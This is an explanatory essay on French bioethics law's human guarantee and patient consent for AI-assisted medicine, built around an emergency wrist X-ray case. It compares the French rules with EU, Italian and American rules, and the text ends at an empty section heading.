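# Guaranteed human intervention and patient consent in AI-assisted medicine under bioethics law

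## Basic terms: bioethics law, human guarantee and consent

The human guarantee (*garantie humaine*) is a French principle that people must supervise medical AI used to help prevent, diagnose or treat disease, either in individual cases or by reviewing samples of its results afterwards. France's 2021 bioethics law gave the principle legal effect and required that patients be told when such AI is in use. A public consultation in the first half of 2026 prepares the law's next revision. People disagree about how much a person must do for the supervision to be meaningful, and about what a patient can accept or refuse.

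A man comes to an emergency department at night with a painful wrist after a fall. A radiographer takes an X-ray, and a program analyses the image and displays "no fracture". The doctor on duty, who is not a radiologist, presses on the wrist and finds a tender spot. She can send him home, splint the wrist as a precaution, order a scan, or leave the diagnosis open until a radiologist arrives in the morning. She also has to decide whether to tell him that software analysed the image and found no fracture, and whether to mention any doubts she has.

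Programs like this one are already in use. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026) gives fracture detection in emergency departments as its first example of AI in care. It is a draft guide from HAS, France's health-quality authority, and CNIL, its data-protection authority. It cites a July 2025 survey by the French hospital federation in which 65% of the 110 participating public hospitals already used AI routinely. According to the draft, France has no special liability regime for doctors who use AI, so a court would judge a doctor's conduct by the ordinary rules, including how much latitude she gave the program.

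### The software at stake

The fracture program reads images, as do most medical AI systems according to the Conseil de l'Europe's *Rapport sur l'application de l'intelligence artificielle dans les soins de santé* (2024), which put the number of medical algorithms cleared by the American regulator at more than 950. Other programs compute risk scores, such as those used to rank patients in a waiting room by urgency, or help to set doses, as in radiotherapy. Chatbots answer patients' questions or draft the doctor's report. Agents carry out steps themselves. In the wrist case, an agent might write the discharge letter, send it and cancel the follow-up appointment. An image reader's output has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent may already have acted by the time a person checks its work, too late to prevent the action.

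The same program's role can also change with staffing. Renner and colleagues distinguish software that assists a professional, software that replaces one, and software that makes up for a professional who is missing. When a radiologist is in the building, the fracture program provides a second reading. At night in a small hospital, it stands in for the absent radiologist, and the only person available to check it may have less training in reading X-rays than a radiologist has.

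### Bioethics laws and the bodies behind them

A French bioethics law is an Act of Parliament that sets rules for medical practice and research on the human body and the embryo. Parliament passed three such Acts in 1994 and one each in 2004, 2011 and 2021. According to AP-HP (2024), the Paris public hospital group, one of the first Acts, the law of 29 July 1994, wrote into article 16-3 of the civil code that nobody may interfere with a person's body without medical necessity and, outside emergencies, prior consent. Later Acts covered assisted reproduction, embryo research, genetics and organ donation, and the 2021 Act added digital health.

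AI is a slightly odd fit among these subjects, since an algorithm that reads an X-ray does nothing to the body. The 2021 law also made room for AI by extending the remit of the CCNE, the national consultative ethics committee for the life sciences and health, to the health consequences of advances in any field of knowledge. The CCNE, founded in 1983, publishes non-binding opinions and organises the *États généraux de la bioéthique*, the national public consultation on bioethics.

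*Les lois françaises de bioéthique* (Thouvenin, 2019) traces the duty to hold that consultation before any reform to the 2011 law. The CCNE must now also hold one at least every five years, even if the government has no bill ready. Revision is slower and less regular. The 2011 law called for a parliamentary review within seven years; the consultation opened in January 2018, but the new law followed only in August 2021. In 2026 the hearings, regional debates and other events ran from 21 January to 25 May. The CCNE's report on that round, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), warns that the exercise is not a poll and that the report is not a CCNE opinion. Its purpose is to collect arguments, including those of minorities, before Parliament takes up the subject.

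### A trap in translation

Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, the AI article of the 2021 law, covers medical devices that contain a *traitement de données algorithmique*. In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, David Gruson, co-founder of Ethik-IA, a group that has promoted the human guarantee since 2017, shortens this to *traitement algorithmique* when he explains the article. Both phrases mean algorithmic processing, the running of an algorithm on data, though English readers may take "algorithmic treatment" to mean medical treatment.

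The confusion matters because the same code also uses *traitement* in the medical sense. Article L. 1111-4 requires the patient's free and informed consent to any such *traitement*. It does not follow that AI requires consent because it is an "algorithmic treatment", since the two articles use *traitement* in different senses, which a careless translation can hide. In data-protection law, the *responsable de traitement* is the data controller, usually the hospital, and not the doctor in charge of the treatment.

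### Four grades of human intervention

"People must supervise the AI" can describe very different working nights. Applied to the wrist, the main possibilities are these.

1. A person decides every case. The doctor looks at the film herself before the man leaves, and weighs "no fracture" against the tender spot. This is a human in the loop: nothing takes effect until she has decided.
2. A person can override. The program's result goes into the record and the man goes home on the strength of it, unless the doctor steps in. She has the power to stop the process, but no rule makes her look.
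3. People review samples afterwards. Nobody rereads the film that night. Once a month a panel of radiologists goes through a share of the "no fracture" films. If this one is among them, the hospital can call the man back, weeks late. If it is not, he gains nothing, though the panel may notice a pattern of misses and spare later patients.
4. People approve and monitor the system. Experts test the program before the hospital installs it, set the threshold at which it flags a fracture, and then follow its error figures. No one checks individual films, so news of a missed fracture comes mostly from patients who return still in pain.

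The term "human guarantee" covers both the doctor who reads each film and the panel that rereads a sample. Gruson favors this broad meaning. He argues for supervision by "colleges of human guarantee" at critical points that professionals, patients and designers choose together. He opposes supervision at every step because he thinks it would block innovation.

Renner and colleagues ask for much more. They recommend that a person review all of the AI's results where these strongly affect a patient's care, and they reserve lighter, targeted checks for non-clinical uses. Their example of a sound hospital protocol is that no diagnosis and no decision to withhold treatment should rest on the AI alone. Sending a man home with "no fracture" is a decision to withhold treatment, so the doctor must look at the image. They also consider screening in which nobody rereads the images that the software has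 cleared. They judge this contrary to present rules but call for a democratic debate on whether to allow it. On this reading of the law, sample reviews and system monitoring can supplement the individual check but cannot replace it. People who endorse "human supervision" may therefore expect quite different staffing costs, depending on which checks they mean.

The line between deciding and merely being able to override is also harder to draw in practice than in theory. Suppose the protocol requires the doctor to confirm every result with a click. On a quiet night she studies the film first. On a crowded one she may just click, which is rubber-stamping, or formal approval without real examination. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes this more likely. Under the same protocol, the hospital has then moved from having the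 doctor decide to something close to merely letting her override. Renner and colleagues assign the supervision of care decisions to the professional who has taken charge of the patient, here the doctor on duty, but they acknowledge that there is no standard yet for organising it. They ask what specialty the checker should have and how soon the check should happen, but give no general answer to either question.

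### The ordinary rules on information and consent

The French public health code required doctors to inform their patients long before AI, and the modern form of this duty dates from the patients' rights law of 4 March 2002. Under article L. 1111-2, available in English in French Business Law's *Article L1111-2 of the French Public Health Code*, patients have a right to know the usefulness, urgency and consequences of the proposed investigations, treatments or preventive measures, and their frequent or serious risks that are normally foreseeable. They must also be told about the alternatives and the likely consequences of refusal. Every health professional must provide this information within his or her own field, in a personal conversation, unless urgency or impossibility prevents it. If a patient prefers not to know a diagnosis, the doctor must respect that wish, except where other people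 risk infection. In a dispute, the professional or hospital must prove that the conversation took place, and may use any form of evidence.

Under Article L. 1111-4, the patient makes the decision together with the professional, may refuse care, and may withdraw consent at any time. The doctor must explain the consequences of a refusal and then respect it. If the refusal endangers the patient's life, the patient must repeat it within a reasonable time. If the patient cannot express a wish, the doctor consults the "trusted person" the patient has named, or the family, unless an emergency leaves no time.

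The CCNE's *Changes in the Ethical Issues Relating to Consent in Healthcare* (2021) defines "free and informed" consent as agreement given without real or felt pressure, after fair and clear information suited to the patient's level of understanding, and with an awareness of the other options. The committee treats consent as a process that can change and be withdrawn, and gives the conversation more weight as evidence than a signature on a standard form. *Consentement aux soins* (2024), a fact sheet from the patients' federation France Assos Santé, likewise states that spoken consent is enough, outside a list of exceptions, and is preferable to a signed sheet that doesn't show whether the patient understood.

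Consent is needed for a broad class of acts, including the ordinary physical examination and further investigations, according to the doctors' professional body, the Conseil national de l’Ordre des médecins, in *Article 36 (article R.4127-36 du code de la santé publique)*. So the doctor needs the man's agreement, usually a nod, to press on his wrist, X-ray it and splint it. It is much less clear whether she needs his agreement on who or what reads the image. The code's list of things to explain covers the investigation and its risks, but nothing specific about how the doctor reaches her interpretation.

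### Four things that go by the name of consent

Much of the public argument about "consent to AI" fails to distinguish between being informed, agreeing to care, agreeing to the use of data, and being able to refuse the use of an algorithm. Any one of these could be true of a patient without the others.

Professionals must tell patients when they use AI in their care, according to a public leaflet from HAS (2026). For AI in medical devices, this obligation comes from article L. 4001-3. Renner and colleagues propose three levels of information: a general notice such as a poster or web page, a standard sentence in the examination report for patients whose care involved a particular system, and a full explanation beforehand where the AI carries serious risks. A fracture program would normally call for the sentence in the report. The patient may well read it only after the doctor has acted, so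 professionals can fully meet the duty to inform without giving the patient a choice.

Consent to care is a patient's agreement to procedures such as an X-ray or a splint. Renner and colleagues advise hospitals not to ask for separate consent to AI in ordinary care, because they find the procedure too cumbersome for most uses and because the relationship between patient and professional is unequal. The second reason is weaker than it seems, since the same inequality affects consent to surgery, and nobody proposes to stop asking for that. They leave hospitals free to seek an "ethical consent", which is not legally required, for uses with particular risks. In any case, the civil code requires consent to record a patient's identifiable voice or image, which matters for software that drafts reports from consultation audio.

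The legal basis for using the man's health data is a separate question from whether he agreed to the splint. The program must process his data to analyse the X-ray, but CNIL's position is that his permission is not the legal ground for doing so. A hospital can rely on its public-interest task or its legitimate interests, together with the exception for medicine in EU data-protection law, provided that the staff involved are bound by professional secrecy. If the hospital or the manufacturer later wants to use his X-ray to improve the program, that is a new act of processing that needs its own legal basis, and he must be informed of it. He also has a right to object at any time when professionals exchange or share information about him, as France Assos Santé's *Droit du patient au respect de sa vie privée* (2024) explains.

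A patient who can refuse the AI could still have an X-ray and have it read only by a human. The ordinary right to refuse treatment does not clearly extend that far. It lets the patient decline the X-ray itself, which is a poor option for someone who may have a broken wrist. Renner and colleagues pair information with a "right to object" in most situations, but the objection in their list of legal rights is to the processing of personal data. A successful objection would keep the program off without guaranteeing that a radiologist reads the X-ray instead. They also warn that publishing a full list of a hospital's AI systems may lead patients to refuse them, even though some procedures can no longer be done without such software. Some reformers propose a right to a decision without AI, which would have to oblige the hospital to keep someone available day and night who can read the X-ray unaided.

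## What French bioethics law requires

### From five "keys" to a government bill

In February 2018, during the national consultation that prepared the 2021 law, Gruson's group Ethik-IA published five "keys" for regulating AI in health care. The group listed informing patients and obtaining their consent as one key and the human guarantee as another, so consent and human supervision entered the debate together as separate demands. The other three keys were to scale the rules to the sensitivity of the health data, help professionals whose jobs AI would change, and set up independent external supervision.

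In opinion 129, its September 2018 contribution to the revision of the law, the CCNE recommended that Parliament write the human guarantee into statute, and defined it as human supervision of every use of digital technology in health. It also recommended that anyone who wished should be able, at any time, to reach a person who could give them all the information about their care. The committee held that people should be told beforehand that AI would play a part in their care, so that they could give free and informed consent. These large demands are in tension with another passage of the same opinion, in which the committee gave priority to the spread of digital technology in health and wanted as little binding law on the subject as possible.

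The government's bill of 24 July 2019 was much narrower. It dropped the right to reach a human being and any mention of consent to the use of AI. Article 11 dealt with AI in three short paragraphs. It required a professional who gave a patient the results of a preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic act to mention any algorithm that had processed massive data for that act, and to explain how the algorithm worked. A professional also had to take part in adapting the algorithm's parameters to the patient, and could change them. The professionals concerned were to have access to a record of the algorithm's operations and the data it had used.

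Parliament then took nearly two years, mostly because members disagreed about assisted reproduction for female couples and single women. The National Assembly passed the bill on first reading in October 2019, and the Senate passed a different version in February 2020. The chambers still disagreed after second readings, and a joint committee of deputies and senators failed to agree on a text in February 2021, so the Assembly decided alone on 29 June. Article 11 of the bill became article 17 of the law of 2 August 2021, which added article L. 4001-3 to the public health code.

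### What changed between the bill and the law

Little of the government's wording survived.

| Point | Bill of July 2019 | Article L. 4001-3, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any algorithmic processing of massive data for prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Medical devices whose algorithm learned from massive data |
| Who informs the patient | The professional who communicates the results | The professional who decides to use the device must make sure that the patient knows |
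| Content of the information | The use of the algorithm and how it operates | The use of the device and, where applicable, the resulting interpretation |
| Timing | With the results, by implication | No stated moment, though "has been informed" suggests beforehand |
| Human intervention | A professional takes part in adapting the parameters to the patient and can change them | No such clause |
| What professionals can see | A trace of the algorithm's operations and data | The fact that a colleague used the device, the patient's data that went into it, and the results |
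| Designers' duty | None | To make sure that users can have an explanation of how the algorithm works |
| Further rules | None foreseen | A ministerial order on the types of device and how to use them, after opinions from HAS and CNIL |

The new definition of the systems covered matters in the wrist case. The fracture program analyses only a few images of one wrist, so a lawyer could have argued that it did not use massive data and that the bill did not cover it. Under the final wording, the test is how the algorithm learned, and a program that learned from a large collection of X-rays clearly meets it. But the article is restricted to medical devices, so it does not cover a program that drafts consultation reports if that program has no medical purpose in the legal sense, or a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her phone. It also excludes programs whose rules experts wrote by hand,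 even if doctors rely on them heavily.

The bill would have placed the duty to inform on the emergency doctor, because she gives the man his result. The final article places it on the professional who "decides to use" the device, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. In many hospitals nobody makes that decision at night, because the hospital bought the program months ago and it analyses every X-ray of a limb as soon as the radiographer has taken it. The professional who decides could be the doctor, when she reads the program's result, or the head of radiology, who decided for everybody when the department installed it. Since the professional only has to "make sure" that the patient knows, he or she can leave the task to a colleague or a printed notice. This is practical, but each person in the chain can easily assume that someone else has informed the patient.

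The information given to the patient also changed, arguably for the better, from how the algorithm operates to what it concluded. Most people with a sore wrist would learn little from an account of the algorithm, whereas the man can weigh an interpretation of "no fracture" and ask about it. However, the words "where applicable" (*le cas échéant*) weaken the clause, because the article does not specify when an interpretation is worth passing on.

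Designers must make the algorithm's workings explainable to its "users", a word that Renner and colleagues' draft guide of February 2026 applies to the professionals who operate the system. A patient can ask the doctor to pass the explanation on, but article L. 4001-3 gives the patient no right to demand it from the manufacturer. A general explanation of how the program works may not tell the doctor why it found nothing on a particular image. The doctor can see the program's input and output. The bill would have added a record of the steps in between, though it is unclear how useful such a record would be for a neural network with millions of parameters.

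### Does the law "enshrine" the human guarantee?

Article L. 4001-3 does not contain the words *garantie humaine*, although the 2021 law is often said to enshrine the human guarantee. The article does not oblige a professional to look at the image, approve the result or review a sample afterwards, and it does not provide for the "colleges" that Gruson wanted. The emergency doctor would have complied fully if she had made sure that the man knew about the program and then sent him home based only on its result.

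The clause that Parliament removed would not have prevented this either. It covered adapting an algorithm's parameters to a patient, for example when a doctor lowers the threshold for flagging a fracture because the patient has fragile bones. Fracture programs usually run with the same settings for everybody, so the clause would usually not have required any intervention. It would have guaranteed professionals some control over the settings of some systems, but it is a stretch to call that a duty to decide each case. The clause was the bill's only mention of human intervention, and even with it the bill did not require a human in the loop.

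The article is better described as giving professionals some of the means of supervision without obliging them to supervise. Defenders of the word "enshrine" can argue that it presupposes human supervision, since it is addressed to a professional who decides to use a device, gives colleagues access to the data and results, and requires designers to explain their product to the people who work with it. These provisions would be pointless if nobody were expected to exercise judgement. The argument has some force as an account of what Parliament intended, but a duty that a text merely presupposes is difficult to enforce.

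HAS and CNIL appear to read article L. 4001-3 in the same way. Renner and colleagues list it among the legal obligations in their chapter on informing patients, but do not mention it in their chapter on automated decisions and human control, which sets out the law on that subject at length. They derive the duty to supervise from European law, the patients' rights provisions of the public health code and the code of medical ethics.

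The final article does not require patient consent. The CCNE had wanted prior information as a step towards consent, but Parliament kept only the duty to inform. The article also gives professionals some rights of access. Consent to care is still governed by article L. 1111-4, which applied before 2021 and has no specific provisions on algorithms.

### A missing order and no penalty

An important part of the article's content depends on an order that the minister of health must issue on the nature of the devices concerned and how they are used. In principle, that order could have restored human review as a condition of using certain devices. In February 2026, four and a half years after the law, Renner and colleagues noted that the implementing texts were still in preparation and urged professionals to act as though they already existed.

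The missing ministerial order also has a legal consequence. Under article 1 of the civil code, a provision that cannot operate without implementing measures comes into force only with those measures. A hospital that had told its patients nothing could argue that the duty to inform is not yet in force, since no minister has defined the devices. The counter-argument seems stronger, because a doctor can tell a patient that software analysed his X-ray without a ministerial order, and the article creating the duty already describes the devices in general terms. Renner and colleagues count the duty among current obligations. In its leaflet for patients, HAS goes further and applies the duty to professional AI tools without limiting it to medical devices. An order would still help patients and hospitals by settling the question.

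Article L. 4001-3 also carries no specific penalty. A patient who learned about the program months later would have to rely on general law. French courts can compensate a patient whom a doctor failed to inform, but only if harm occurred. The compensation is either for a lost chance of avoiding the harm or for having had no opportunity to prepare for it. If the fracture program was right and the wrist healed, the man could complain of a breach but would almost certainly receive no damages. If the program was wrong, he must still show that knowing about it could have changed something, for instance that he would have asked for a second reading. The medical council can discipline a doctor for failing to inform a patient, and organisations that conceal how they use personal data can be fined under data-protection law. Renner and colleagues warn professionals of a "legal risk" but name no sanction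 specific to AI.

Pressure on hospitals comes more from certification. HAS inspects them periodically, and since September 2025 its criteria have included two on AI. These two were one reason HAS and CNIL began preparing their joint guide.

### The guide of November 2026

The two authorities consulted on a draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026). They adopted the final text on 18 November and published it on 27 November. CNIL's consultation questionnaire (2026) covered twelve draft sheets, with information and consent in the seventh and automated decisions in the eighth. The final guide has eleven sheets, two of them on information, consent and patients' rights, according to Teston's *IA en santé* (2026), written for the trade outlet Buzz-esanté. The guide applies to hospitals, clinics, health centres and independent practices, and to AI used in care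 whether or not the software is a medical device, so its scope is wider than that of article L. 4001-3.

The guide creates no new obligations. Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, an article for the doctors' magazine Egora, describes it as a clarification of rules previously scattered across several texts. CNIL's official page, *IA en contexte de soins*, presents it as help with using AI lawfully and respecting patients' rights over their data. Ignoring it still carries risk. In the February draft, Renner and colleagues sorted their advice into legal obligations, standard recommendations for most settings, advanced recommendations that were optional for each hospital, and reflexes to adopt in every case. They added that a standard recommendation could serve as a reference in an audit, a certification visit or a lawsuit. A judge deciding whether a doctor used AI carefully would look for a professional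 norm, and few others exist.

The more detailed rules below come from the February draft. Where the final guide settles a point, the text says so.

#### When information is enough

According to Teston, the final guide contains no general duty to obtain specific consent for each use of AI. This is consistent with the draft, in which Renner and colleagues advised against such consent in ordinary care.

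The draft by Renner and colleagues gives hospitals model wording. A report might end with a statement that a named system and version helped to produce it and that a named doctor validated it. Another sentence tells the patient that a system may contribute to diagnosis under the supervision of a named doctor. Naming both the program and the doctor is useful because a patient with doubts then knows whom to ask. Renner and colleagues exempt purely technical software, such as a program that sharpens a scan, from individual notice. The most demanding level of information is a full explanation beforehand. Their example is care that depends mainly on an AI prediction, with no other clinical evidence that a human could verify. The wrist case is far from this, because the doctor has the film, the tender spot and the man's account of his fall.

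Article L. 4001-3 requires the professional to make sure that the patient "has been informed", but the patient sees the sentence in the report only afterwards. A poster in the waiting room can be read earlier, but it says only that the hospital may use AI for some patients. Together they may satisfy the article, though it is doubtful that they serve its purpose for a patient who would have wanted to ask a question while the doctor was still in the room.

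The tone Renner and colleagues recommend for the information is also open to question. They worry that AI may frighten patients, so they advise professionals to avoid technical terms and words that cause anxiety, and to focus on expected benefits such as safety and speed. Simple language is clearly right, but article L. 1111-2 also gives patients a right to know about frequent or serious risks, and a missed fracture is a foreseeable risk of a program that detects fractures. An explanation that dwells on benefits is closer to promotion than to what the code requires for any other part of an examination. Renner and colleagues also write that a patient who has received no information cannot fully consent to the proposed care, which fits poorly with their draft's relaxed position on consent. If they are right, the use of AI is sometimes relevant to consent to care itself, and informing the patient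 afterwards cannot repair that consent.

#### When the patient must agree

The clearest case is recording, because many doctors now use software that records the consultation and drafts the notes. Teston writes that, in the final guide, HAS and CNIL recommend that professionals inform patients and obtain their agreement before recording voice or video or taking photographs. Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, written for the technology site Clubic, puts it more strongly, calling the patient's agreement indispensable for voice recording. The difference is probably one of phrasing, since the rule comes from the civil code and a guide can recommend something that the law already requires.

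A patient can refuse software that takes notes but has no equivalent power over software that looks for his fracture. This is a little strange, since an error in the notes may put a wrong word in his file, while an error in reading the X-ray may leave him without the use of his hand for months. The difference arose because French law long ago gave people control over recordings of their voice and face, and an X-ray of a wrist contains neither. Nobody designed the rule around the relative dangers of medical software.

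Outside these cases, patients must still consent to the medical acts that have always required consent. Under the draft, the patient can give the optional "ethical consent" orally, or the professional can record it by ticking a box, which is weak evidence that the patient understood.

#### Who validates an AI-written report

The emergency doctor might let such a program draft her notes on the wrist. According to Frapin, the final guide specifies who must validate this kind of report. In the February draft, Renner and colleagues excluded anyone absent from the consultation or procedure, giving the medical secretary as an example.

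Their reason is sound, because programs that generate text sometimes insert plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations. The draft letter might record normal sensation in the fingers when the doctor never tested it. A secretary would not notice the error, because the sentence is grammatical, medically ordinary and consistent with the rest of the letter. Only someone who was there can know that the test did not take place. This is one of the few points in the draft where the human checker is chosen based on what that person can detect.

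The rule takes up some of the time that the software promises to save doctors, whose letters secretaries have long typed and tidied. Renner and colleagues point out that the doctor may also have to speak her findings aloud during the examination so that the program can capture them. If she finds a tender spot on the wrist but doesn't mention it, the report may leave it out. She must then notice the omission when she rereads the report, which is generally harder than noticing an error.

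#### What real human control requires

The final guide still centres on human supervision, and Loupia reports that independent doctors must validate each decision they make with the help of AI. The draft gives the legal reasoning. EU data-protection law forbids decisions that seriously affect a person without meaningful human involvement, unless a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Renner and colleagues found no French or European text that authorises such decisions in care, and they considered consent generally unsuited to that setting. They also cited two articles of the public health code. Under article L. 1111-4, patients make decisions about their health together with a professional, and under article R. 4127-5, doctors may not give up their professional independence. They concluded that fully automated decisions about a patient's care are unlawful in France.

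The argument is weakest on consent. Even if explicit consent is impractical in most situations, the European regulation still allows it as an exception. A clinic that offered a fully automated reading to patients who explicitly asked for it could argue that it met the condition. It would still have to explain how a doctor kept her independence in a process that involved no doctor. The conclusion therefore probably holds, but because of medical law more than data-protection law.

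Renner and colleagues argue that human intervention must involve more than signing off on the AI's result, citing a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scoring. However well researchers have validated the system, they ask for a trained professional who has all the information and means needed for the task. She should compare the AI's result with her own clinical reasoning and the patient's circumstances. Hospitals should guarantee explicitly that she is free to disagree, and set out alert thresholds and responsibilities in their protocols. Hospitals should also analyse incidents regularly and tighten supervision where the same type of error recurs.

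The draft suggests that a doctor who departs from the AI's result should, where necessary, record the medical or human reasons in the patient's file. This may encourage tired doctors to accept the result if they can do so with one click but have to write a paragraph to disagree. Renner and colleagues partly correct for this in their chapter on record-keeping, which recommends noting in each case whether the professional took the result into account and what clinical choice followed. That evens out the paperwork somewhat, but doctors who disagree are still the ones expected to explain why.

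The draft also assigns no level of supervision to clinical uses of modest impact, such as a routine measurement on a scan. These fall between high-impact decisions, which get full review, and non-clinical uses, which get lighter checks. The general recommendation that a human should supervise every individual decision presumably covers them, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many people to employ.

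Renner and colleagues set out conditions for screening in which no professional rereads the images that the AI has cleared, should society choose to permit it. The hospital would need a system with suitable thresholds for missed disease and false alarms, and would have to keep checking both. At national level, they call for an organised strategy that does not widen inequalities, and for the opinions of the specialties and of patients' representatives. They also raise the possibility of compensation through ONIAM, the public office that pays for medical accidents for which nobody is at fault. A patient whose cancer the software missed could not blame a doctor for failing to read the images, because no doctor would have been required to read them.

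### The rules applied to the wrist

The doctor has obligations even before the fracture program displays a result. The program must have the CE mark that allows a medical device on the European market. Under the draft guide, the doctor must also follow its instructions for use, which means making sure that the manufacturer intended it for wrists and for patients of this patient's age. If the instructions cover only adults and the hospital uses the program on a child, the hospital risks taking on the legal responsibilities of a manufacturer.

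The clinician needs the patient's agreement to examine and X-ray him, but no separate agreement for the program's analysis. Someone must make sure that he knows about the program, and because it is unclear who "decided to use" it, her safest course is to tell him herself. She need only say that a program has analysed the image and found no fracture. She should also tell him about her own doubt at the same time. Article L. 4001-3 does not mention this, but the ordinary duty to inform covers the alternatives, and she cannot explain why a splint or a scan might be sensible without saying that the tender spot worries her. If she wants software to record the conversation, she has to ask first, and if he declines, she can write the notes as usual.

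As the authorities read the law, she may not send him home based on the program's result alone, even if she clicks to confirm it. She has to compare the X-ray with what she felt when she examined his wrist. If she splints the wrist although the program found no fracture, she should note why. The patient record should include both the AI's result and her decision. Renner and colleagues propose keeping the result as long as the rest of the file, normally up to twenty years after the patient's last visit, so that in a later dispute a court could see what the program displayed and how she responded.

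These rules do not ensure that the person supervising the system can detect a fracture it misses. She must have the competence, training and authority to supervise it, but no text requires her to be a radiologist. She could study the X-ray carefully, miss the same faint fracture line as the program, and send the patient home, and she would still have complied. A radiologist might find the fracture the next morning. Whether the hospital owes the patient that second reading depends on its own protocol and the ordinary standard of medical care. Article L. 4001-3 does not address second readings.

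## European Union, Italian and American rules

HAS and CNIL base much of the doctor's duty to check the X-ray on EU data-protection law. EU law also sets conditions under which software may decide alone. Several legislatures outside France have written their own rules on medical AI. Some reserve the decision for a human, while others only require that patients be told about the software. Very few require patient consent.

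### Reserving the decision for a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, is the closest European law comes to requiring that a person decide. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Sending a man home with an untreated fracture would surely affect him to that degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the result. According to a recital, such decisions should not concern a child.

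The rule is stricter for health data. Even where an exception applies, an automated decision may use health data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The medical care exception that hospitals normally rely on does not apply here, so a hospital would need explicit consent or such a law to let the program decide alone.

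The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when no human intervenes. On that description, a single click by the doctor might be enough to make the decision hers and take the hospital outside article 22. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this position much harder to defend in a case about credit.

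The case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the erasure of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court then asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

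The CJEU held that a credit agency's score could itself count as a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges also read article 22 as a prohibition, which organisations must respect even if nobody invokes it.

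#### A doctor who nearly always agrees

The judgment does not mention medicine, so applying it to doctors is an inference, though a fairly natural one in the worst case. If the emergency doctor approves every result without checking it, the program determines the man's care much as a low score determined the loan, and the hospital is in effect making automated decisions under a doctor's name.

The court, though, was closing a gap between two companies, whereas a single hospital runs the program and employs the doctor, so the patient knows where to complain. The doctor also has her own evidence, the film and the tender wrist. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the judges relied on the German court's account of how lenders use scores. A medical case would presumably depend on similar evidence about what doctors in a particular hospital do.

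A high rate of agreement would be poor evidence by itself that a doctor is simply following the program. Suppose the program reads 94 of every 100 wrist films correctly and the doctor, working alone, reads 92 correctly, with unrelated errors. They would still agree on about 87 films, mostly because both are right. In practice, both tend to miss faint fractures, which pushes agreement higher. If her final decisions match the program's on 997 films out of 1,000, it is hard to believe she is reading independently, but she may have looked again after each disagreement and honestly changed her mind. A hospital can tell whether she reconsidered or simply deferred only if she records her own reading before she sees the program's.

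A hospital can use AI without the patient's consent to it because a doctor makes the decision. If a court found that doctors were merely passing on the program's results, the hospital would need explicit consent or an authorising law, and in ordinary French care it would have neither. A separate bill to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU legislature on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

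#### Italy's rule for doctors

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), published two days later, regulates AI in general and covers health care and disability in article 7. Under the article's fifth paragraph, AI systems support prevention, diagnosis, care and the choice of therapy, but the decision is always left to members of the medical profession, a rule that article L. 4001-3 does not state. Other paragraphs forbid discriminatory selection of patients for care and require that systems be reliable and be periodically checked and updated.

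FNOMCeO, the national federation of Italian medical orders, circulated the article to its local presidents under the heading "medical act" in *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025). The heading is telling because the rule protects doctors' professional territory as well as patients. It is unclear how the rule applies to care in which nurses or physiotherapists routinely make decisions, since the text mentions only the medical profession.

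The Italian rule leaves the decision to the doctor but does not specify how the doctor must reach it, so a doctor who approves every result without opening the image has still formally decided. Under article 3 of the same law, the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which does not reserve diagnosis for doctors. A manufacturer could therefore argue that article 7 adds nothing. But article 3 probably concerns duties attached to the systems, not who may diagnose, which medical law has always settled. Otherwise the fifth paragraph of article 7 would have no effect. Even on this reading, article 7 contains no penalty.

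#### American limits on insurers and therapists

In the United States, individual states have written most of the rules discussed here. Many health insurers use software to review whether the care a doctor requests is medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

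This rule is more specific than article 22 or the Italian law because it lists what the human must take into account. An insurer's doctor who rejected hundreds of requests without opening the files would breach it, even if well qualified. Proving the breach would require records of which files the doctor opened and for how long. The law does not bind employers that insure their staff out of their own funds under federal rules.

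SB 1120 restricts only decisions that go against the patient. It is usually read as still letting insurers use software to approve requests without human involvement. The same approach in an emergency department would let the fracture program refer a patient to a specialist by itself, but not discharge one. This would help where staff are scarce, but it assumes that false alarms are harmless, which is closer to the truth for an insurance approval than for an unnecessary scan or operation.

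Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on psychotherapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. They may use AI for administrative work and, under conditions, for supporting tasks such as preparing notes. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, so whether it applies to a chatbot depends largely on whether the makers call their product therapy.

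In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal these laws, but a court could strike any of them down.

### Requiring the means of oversight

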